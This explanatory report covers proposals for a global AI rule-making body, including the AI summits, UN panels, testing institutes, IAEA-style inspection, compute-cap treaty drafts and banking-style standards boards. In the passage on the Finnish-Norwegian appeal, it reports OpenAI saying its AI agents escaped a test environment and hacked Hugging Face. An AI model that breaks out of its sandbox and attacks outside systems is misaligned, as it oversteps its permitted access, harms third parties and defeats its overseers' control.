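# A global rule-making body for AI companies: the proposals, the obstacles, and the G20 route

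## What a global rule-maker for AI would do, and what exists already

A global rule-making body for artificial intelligence (AI) would write common safety rules for the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The version discussed here would include the United States, China and India. No such body exists. During 2026, governments, company heads and scholars proposed designs that borrow from the bodies dealing with atomic energy, banking, aviation and money laundering. They disagree about what the body could do and who would have to join.

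OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, backed a governance body close to this version in May 2026. The United States would lead it, China would be a member, and it would coordinate on safety, standards and oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. The idea surfaced as President Donald Trump landed in Beijing for what Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) described as the first state visit there by an American leader in nine years. The reported plan did not include India. A month later, at the Évian summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, AI executives offered the leaders a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept, provided that governments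 and civil society joined the drafting and that somebody could enforce the standards.

In September, Finland and Norway led more than 20 leaders in asking for mandatory safety tests and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China and India did not sign. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that month that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", as LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. He plans to pursue this in 2027, when the United Kingdom chairs the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. He wants leaders there to adopt a text called the Manchester Compact. He did not say in the speech which organisation, if any, would write and maintain the standards.

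Indian officials want to take part wherever AI rules are made. Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in October that safety rules should come from a consultation that includes India, not from China and the United States alone. Together, these calls include most of the elements of a three-power body, but none names all three countries as members of one organisation with stated powers.

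### Why these three countries

The case for American membership is that Washington has more direct legal power over the world's biggest AI companies than any other government. The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting* described those companies as nearly all American. China is the only other country with genuine frontier capability, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express. Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download and run. The article points out that those models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so a regime that governed only Western developers would not reach them. A company or a criminal that disliked the rules could switch to a Chinese model.

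Computing power is just as concentrated. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so these two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the places where anyone could train one. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the British plan needs the support of both.

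India does not build frontier models, so its claim is of a different kind. It has 1.4 billion people, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users there, more than anywhere except the United States. A market of that size gives a government bargaining power, because it can require companies to meet a common standard before they sell in the country. Shrivastava based India's case on representation, calling the country one of the leaders of the Global South. Its priorities also differ from those of the two leading powers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) places India among the countries that judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms.

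India's case is the weakest of the three if the test is who could stop a dangerous model. The European Union also has a large market, and unlike India it has a binding law on AI. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained to the same audience as Shrivastava that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark. India matters more if the test is whether most of the world's population will regard the rules as legitimate, which a body of two superpowers and their allies would struggle to achieve.

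### Four separate jobs

Proposals for a global body tend to treat four jobs as one: assessing the science, writing standards, checking compliance and punishing breaches. OpenAI's idea covered "safety, standards and oversight" together. The jobs need different staff and different powers, as a single rule can illustrate. Suppose no company may release a frontier model until tests show that it gives no serious help to an untrained person trying to make a biological weapon.

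Assessing the science means finding out whether the danger is real and whether it can be measured. Researchers would ask, for example, how much a model adds to what a determined person could learn from textbooks, and whether scores on a written virology exam predict success in a laboratory. They would publish their findings and state how uncertain they are. For this they need access to evidence but no authority over anyone.

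Writing the standard means turning that answer into a text a company can follow. The drafters must say which models the rule covers, perhaps by the amount of computing used in training. They must choose the tests and say how hard testers should try to get round the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a cleverly worded one. They must also set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra duties begin, and say whether those duties are stronger safeguards, a delay, or no release at all. Without such detail, two honest laboratories could test the same model and report opposite results. A standard-setting body only writes the text, and its members then put it into their own law or supervision.

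Verification, or checking compliance, requires an outsider who does not have to take the company's word. An inspector would want to rerun the tests on the model and confirm that the version on sale is the one that passed. The inspector would also have to do something harder, which is to look for models that a company or government had never declared.

Finally, a regulator could punish the company by fining it, ordering it to withdraw the model or barring it from the market. International bodies can seldom do any of this to a private firm. They can criticise a member state, suspend it, or invite the other members to act against it. The power to fine a company in California or Hangzhou stays with the government there.

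Each job requires states to give up more than the one before. A state gives up very little by letting scientists write a report, but admitting inspectors to its data centres exposes commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. Some proposals therefore assign the jobs to different institutions. The Indian Express article recommends an expert panel to establish shared facts, internationally agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, cross-border reporting of incidents, and inspection of only the most capable systems, based on monitoring of computing power. National law in the countries where the laboratories operate would make the rules binding.

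### How a rule between governments reaches a company

The two main forms of agreement between states on rules are treaties and soft law. A treaty binds states under international law once they have signed and ratified it. Ratification can be slow. In the United States, it requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Soft law is a set of agreed rules that states expect one another to follow, though they are not legally bound to. It needs no ratification, and governments can revise it quickly.

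The G20 decides by consensus, meaning that a text passes when no member objects. Consensus can produce either a treaty or soft law. It gives every member something close to a veto, which protects the large powers and pulls the wording towards what the most reluctant member will accept.

Companies are not parties to any of these agreements. For the biological-weapons rule to bind a developer, governments would have to agree on the text, and each would then have to pass a statute or instruct a regulator that already has the authority. The regulator would apply the domestic rule to the company, and a court could enforce it. Burnham has this route in mind. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that he told the UN how, in the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 set up small working groups to settle principles that each country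 then put into effect itself. If a government does nothing, developers based there must still obey the rule to sell in a country that has adopted it.

The three powers differ most at the domestic step. China already regulates AI companies through algorithm registries, rules on generative AI and compulsory labels for synthetic content, so a new rule could fit into its existing system. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing or clearance. A bipartisan bill to require safety testing had stalled in Congress by the autumn, according to Gopal and Manjunath's *Can India bell the AI cat?* If the United States signed the biological-weapons rule, little would therefore change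 for American companies until Congress acted.

The UN's work on cyber security gives some idea of what soft law can do and how long it takes. The UN first convened a group of government experts in 2004, and the group did not produce its 11 voluntary norms until 2015. Under these norms, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. The next round of talks deadlocked, and in 2018 the General Assembly split the work into one track sponsored by Russia and another backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, and the permanent UN mechanism that followed is still non-binding. The Indian Express article concludes that rivals can reach consensus when they all take part, but that a decade-long process cannot keep up with a technology that changes every few months. The cyber norms apply to states, whereas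 an AI body would have to reach private companies, which adds the domestic step that cyber negotiators could mostly avoid.

### The AI summits

The nearest thing to a standing international process is a series of summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The series has no treaty or secretariat. Each host sets the agenda and drafts the declaration, and the signatories have changed from one meeting to the next.

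| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 to 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

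Some of the signatory counts need care. Press reports often confuse Seoul's two texts, a leaders' declaration from ten countries and the EU, and the broader ministers' statement in the table. For New Delhi, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* later reported 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures could explain the difference, but neither article mentions any.

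The summit agreements became less substantial as the list grew. The Bletchley Declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier models, and the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Seoul summit went furthest towards rules for companies. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Ministers said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The Paris summit adopted none, and the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign its declaration.

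IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that the New Delhi declaration did not mention frontier AI and that the companies' new pledges focused much less on severe risks than those from Seoul. China signed the declaration despite being almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, according to TIME. The United States also signed, though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". All three powers could sign because the text required nothing of them. The summits have helped to assess the science and have drawn voluntary promises from companies, but they have produced no standards that a regulator could apply, and nobody checks whether companies keep the Seoul promises.

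### The United Nations and the testing institutes

The UN created two bodies with distinct tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which does the first of the four jobs, has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It is partly modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI*. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend any policy, saying that advice would politicise the evidence.

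The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for discussing that evidence. Its first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, so the three powers belong to it. The United States sent a working-level official. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments said the forum should put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups said it should put safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and no authority to adopt rules. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, see two main risks for global AI governance: "hollowness", which they associate with new mechanisms of this sort, and fragmentation into rival regimes, one under the G7 and one under China.

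National testing institutes come closer to the technical work a rule would need. The United Kingdom set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. An international network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or India. Members compare methods and run joint test exercises, which helps assess the science and is a first step towards a shared standard. Some pairs of members go further. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reported that the British and Canadian governments agreed in October 2026 to work on AI security standards that each could recognise. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards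 for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

These institutes check models before release, but only with the company's consent. The American one has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, according to Gopal and Manjunath. The institutes also differ in capacity. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's.

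### What no existing body does

Two older organisations write technical standards for AI that companies may choose to adopt. The International Organization for Standardization, which has members from the United States, China and India, has published a standard on how a company should manage its AI systems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which all three countries belong, works on methods for testing AI. Governments have not authorised either organisation to decide when a frontier model is too dangerous to release, and no government has committed to enforcing such a decision.

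China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Its aims include safety frameworks and standards, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026), but India stayed out and the United States is not a member.

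That leaves the G20, which includes the United States, China and India, holds a leaders' summit every year and already adopts texts on AI by consensus. But it has no permanent staff to draft or maintain a technical standard. Every member backed its most recent agreement on AI, the non-binding Carolina Principles of September 2026, which advises governments against creating new AI regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). No organisation has all three countries as members and a mandate to write safety rules for them to impose on frontier AI companies.

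## The case for an inspecting agency like the one for atomic energy

Safety rules for AI companies would achieve little if nobody could check that the companies obeyed them. People who worry about this want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors into nuclear plants. The AI agency would have the right to inspect frontier companies, and governments would be required to stop any dangerous work it found.

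Supporters of such an agency argue that no country can protect itself alone. A virus designed with a model's help in one country would infect people in others, and a model that can break into computers can do so from anywhere. In September 2026, Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this as his reason for supporting international oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A strict regulator is not much use if a lax one elsewhere lets its companies release the same kind of model. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), a public appeal that Maria Ressa announced at the UN, concluded that only an international agreement could manage a technology that crosses borders.

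Voluntary promises also fail when competitors do not trust each other. Suppose two companies both fear that their next model will be dangerous, and each would delay if the other did. A company that delays alone loses customers to its rival, and the rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Exchanging promises does not solve this, because neither company can check what the other is doing in its data centres. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if companies took them separately and nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

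Governments face the same difficulty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. A trusted inspector would let each side hold back, confident that it would find out in time if the other did not. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, yet both backed international inspection of nuclear plants.

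### How the atomic energy agency works

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957. It was meant to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to make sure that nobody used its help to build weapons. In its early years the agency could inspect only the projects it had assisted and the plants that governments asked it to watch, so a country could join without admitting inspectors to all its plants.

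The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, imposed a wider duty. All members except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised never to acquire one and agreed to accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection system for checking that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A government accepts safeguards by signing an agreement with the agency. The table shows the three kinds of agreement, as defined in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the countries under the two narrower kinds, as listed in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

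| Safeguards agreement | Countries | What the agency checks |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Members of the treaty without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Only the material, plants and equipment named in the agreement |
| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Plants that the agency picks from a list supplied by the government |

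Under a comprehensive agreement, the government first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps the material and how each plant works. It then has to report what enters and leaves each plant. Full accounting excludes ore still in the mine and starts when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

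Material accounting is like stocktaking in a shop. Suppose a plant opens the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 30. Its books should show 420. If the annual stocktake finds 419, one kilogram is unaccounted for. A small gap is normal, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes, but a large or growing one needs an explanation.

IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant's figures by weighing containers, taking samples and comparing the plant's records with the government's reports. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement. The IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance, but it aims to make early detection likely enough to deter a government from cheating.

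For two decades the inspectors concentrated on places that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary extra agreement. Governments that accept it must also report on their uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, sometimes at a day's notice, and can take swabs to look for traces of secret work. They now check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

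When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 countries. The Board can tell the government to correct the breach. It can also withdraw the agency's help and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Council took up the case in 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. North Korea's case had reached the Council in 1993. In 2003 the country announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

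The IAEA can report violations but cannot close a plant. An AI agency that copied it would depend on governments to halt anything. If it also referred violations to the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

### A threshold that inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of knowing roughly how much material they must not lose track of. The IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could explode.

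An inspector can apply the rule to any stock by weighing it and measuring its enrichment. At 90% enrichment, about 28 kilograms of uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 20%, it takes 125 kilograms of uranium to contain the same amount. Two inspectors from rival countries should get the same answer, even if they disagree about what the owner intends to do with the uranium.

The threshold also determines how closely inspectors need to monitor a site. They try to visit often enough to notice in time if anyone removes a significant quantity. A laboratory with a few grams needs much less attention than a plant with hundreds of kilograms. Inspectors can also use the threshold to tell when accounting alone is not enough. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the error could be as large as 8 kilograms. A significant quantity could go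 missing without showing up in the accounts, so inspectors would also need cameras and seals.

These numbers are only partly based on physics. Advisers proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8, because it makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker. Moore calculates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which is a sensitive matter for an agency short of money. Even so, 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1977.

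### The call from Finland and Norway

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the institution he wanted for AI to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched their appeal at the UN on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the appeal, is more cautious than his comparison.

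The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. They also asked UN members to consider setting up an international institution that could write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

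Even if governments built exactly that institution, it could be much weaker than the IAEA. It might enable verification without having its own inspectors, and when a model crossed a threshold, the institution would respond by calling a meeting. The signatories did not say where the thresholds should lie or what governments should do when they met, and they did not ask companies to slow down. A government could support all of this without deciding whether it would ever let foreigners into a data centre, which helps explain why so many leaders could sign.

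Under the request for testing before release, evaluators might also first see a model shortly before its launch, too late to prevent an accident during training or testing. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The IAEA inspects nuclear material while a plant is handling it, and an AI agency with the same purpose would need access during development.

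At the launch, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries were represented. Hindustan Times noted that Britain and France were missing, and so were the United States, China and India. Burnham had not signed, though he called for common global standards at the UN the same month. None of the signatories governs the home country of a leading frontier developer, so even a binding text would not have let them impose the tests on those companies at home.

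Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch and urged UN members to explore the institution it described, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because their makers have to answer for what they build, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also asked for common methods of verifying AI risks. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

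### Draft treaties with binding limits

OpenAI once wanted an agency with much stronger powers. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote in a company post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. This agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres also backed an IAEA-like body that year.

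The company's more recent requests are milder. The US-led body it backed in May 2026 would have a coordinating role. In September Altman briefed the Security Council with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published. The institute campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI and wants governments to license AI systems before companies develop them.

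Others have continued to work on a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft treaty to stop dangerous AI development by limiting computing power. The draft borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues produced a much more detailed draft in November 2025. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher's team thinks that could take decades.

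The draft uses computing power as its equivalent of plutonium. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. A developer could train a new model freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ it would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. For additional training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10²³. These limits are strict enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

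Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who wanted to break the limit sooner would need a cluster large enough to require monitoring, so the threshold would serve as something like the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections.

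The smaller limits would be easier to evade. The same 16 chips could reach 10²² operations in about a week, and 10²³ in less than three months. A developer could therefore do forbidden extra training on an existing model without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

The numbers would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. The 16 chips could then train a model as capable as one at today's limit in about four weeks instead of two years. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as the training itself. They admit that limits on research are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a ban on training effective.

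Two institutions would run the agreement. An Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would set policy and approve surprise inspections. A technical body under a director-general would track chips and oversee the checks. The director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the change. India could join the agreement, and the two founders could invite it to take part in Council debates, but it would have no seat unless they expanded the Council.

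Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other ways of disrupting the project. The draft gives this agency much more power to halt work than the IAEA has, as long as the United States and China agree.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

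Plutonium is hard to make, and each kilogram can be in only one place. If a thief takes 8 kilograms, an inventory will show that they are missing. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original where it was, and an inventory would not reveal the theft. Open-weight developers publish the file on purpose, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

In response, Scher and colleagues propose counting chips instead of models. Chips are expensive physical objects from a few suppliers, and frontier training needs thousands of them. This approach works much less well for existing models than for untrained ones, because running a model takes fewer chips than training it. They acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use. Anthropic's Mythos already exists, so an agency that began work in 2027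 would have to deal with existing dangerous models as well as prevent new ones.

The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants, so commercial ownership does not in itself rule out inspection. But a power company can obey the rules without giving up its product, because its reactors usually run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, far below weapons grade. AI companies cannot separate safe uses from dangerous ones so easily, since a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also better at exploiting them. A limit on dangerous abilities may therefore limit what the company sells. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, hurting the industry and ending the United States' lead. They consider these losses justified to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. Somebody who thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason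 to accept limits set so low, but might still want inspectors to check whether models can help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

The nuclear bargain also depended on a fear the superpowers shared. Their leaders knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. No AI disaster has had a comparable effect. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States and China were not worried enough in 2025 to sign their agreement, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They also note that governments banned blinding laser weapons before they became common. That precedent is weak, because blinding lasers had little commercial value and no great power was relying on them for its economic future.

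Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors in return for promised access to civil nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. An AI agency could offer computing power and expertise. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and Scher and colleagues would offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such help might attract many governments, including India's, which considers the nuclear treaty discriminatory and so refused to join. It would do little to win over the United States or China, which already have the technology and would be giving up the most.

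A harder problem is that the IAEA has its weakest powers in the three countries an AI body most needs. The United States and China choose which of their plants are open to inspection, and India's agreement covers only named items. An AI agency would have to do its most intrusive work in American and Chinese data centres. A closer precedent is the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side inspected the other's weapons. Scher and colleagues draw on those treaties for their two-power council, and they expect both governments to keep using their own intelligence services to monitor each other. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

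Supporters reply that the nuclear system was also built in stages. Governments founded the IAEA 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and inspectors did not get the Additional Protocol until 1997. An AI agency could start with voluntary declarations and incident reports, then gain stronger powers as governments came to trust it or grew more frightened. Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Since a weak agency can become stronger, as the IAEA did, the lack of support for a full treaty today is not a good reason to reject a modest first step.

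But governments may not have 40 years to do this for AI. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal because a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do that while they negotiated, and it would give them practice in compelling companies to cooperate, which an international inspector would need them to do. But it would not show the United States and China what was happening in each other's laboratories.

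The nuclear system grew slowly, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons in the meantime, though Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries lower than it might have been. A similar record would be a considerable success for an agency meant to make AI-assisted attacks rarer, but a failure by the standards of Scher and colleagues, who believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Their own plan to begin with modest steps has the same weakness, because it would protect people only if nobody built a superintelligence before the binding limits took effect.

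## The case for a standards board like those for banking and aviation

A standards board would demand much less of governments than an inspecting agency, because it would not send foreigners into American or Chinese data centres. Officials from national regulators would agree on common rules, and each government would write them into its own law and check its own companies. If a government failed to do this, other countries would close their markets to its AI products. Banks and airlines already work under similar arrangements.

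Supporters usually cite four international bodies, and the United States, China and India belong to all of them. The three governments have therefore already agreed to write rules with other countries and to let foreign officials review how well they apply those rules.

| Body | Members | How it checks them | What a country risks if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions | Peer review | A critical report |
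| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Graded comparison of national rules with the agreed text | A poor grade, and foreign regulators' distrust of its banks |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 193 countries | Safety audits | Other countries' bans on its airlines |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations | Mutual evaluation | A place on a public list, and less foreign money |

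Governments accept these arrangements because they gain something in return. Airlines want to land abroad, and banks want foreign banks to deal with them. Frontier AI companies want to sell everywhere without facing different tests in each country. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that inconsistent national rules could slow the spread of AI, since developers may not want to export to countries that govern it badly. Unlike a cap on computing power, common standards could therefore make the companies money as well as restrain them.

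A board could also start quickly. Of the four bodies, only ICAO rests on a treaty, so an AI board modeled on the other three would not need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. It could begin with one or two rules and add more as regulators learned which tests worked.

### How a common rule reaches a bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) watches for dangers to the world's financial system and coordinates what governments do about them. It includes every G20 country and decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members promise to apply international standards and to undergo peer review. In a review, officials from other members study how a country has handled a problem, question its regulators and draft a report with recommendations. The members discuss the report and publish it. The FSB published reviews of the United States in 2013, China in 2015 and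 India in 2016. It cannot fine a country that ignores the recommendations.

Regulators still pay attention to the FSB, partly because its work gives them a starting point. *Gates Says Self-Regulation Isn't Enough on AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South Africa's financial conduct regulator is waiting for FSB principles before writing its own rules on AI.

The Basel Committee writes the detailed rules for banks. Its best-known rules set the minimum capital a bank must have. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Committee gives riskier types of loans a higher weight, so banks must have more capital for them.

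Suppose a bank has lent $60 billion to companies, with a weight of 100%, and $40 billion to home buyers, with a weight of 30%. Its risk-weighted assets are $60 billion plus $12 billion, or $72 billion. The bank needs capital worth 7% of that, about $5.04 billion. (The 7% consists of a 4.5% minimum and a 2.5% buffer that the bank can run down in bad times, though it then has to limit its dividends.)

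Large banks may use their own statistical models instead of the standard weights, and those models tend to make the loans look safer. If this bank's model produced risk-weighted assets of only $45 billion, it would need $3.15 billion of capital. In December 2017 the Committee limited this advantage by agreeing a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure. For this bank the floor is $52.2 billion, so it would need about $3.65 billion of capital, $500 million more than under its own model.

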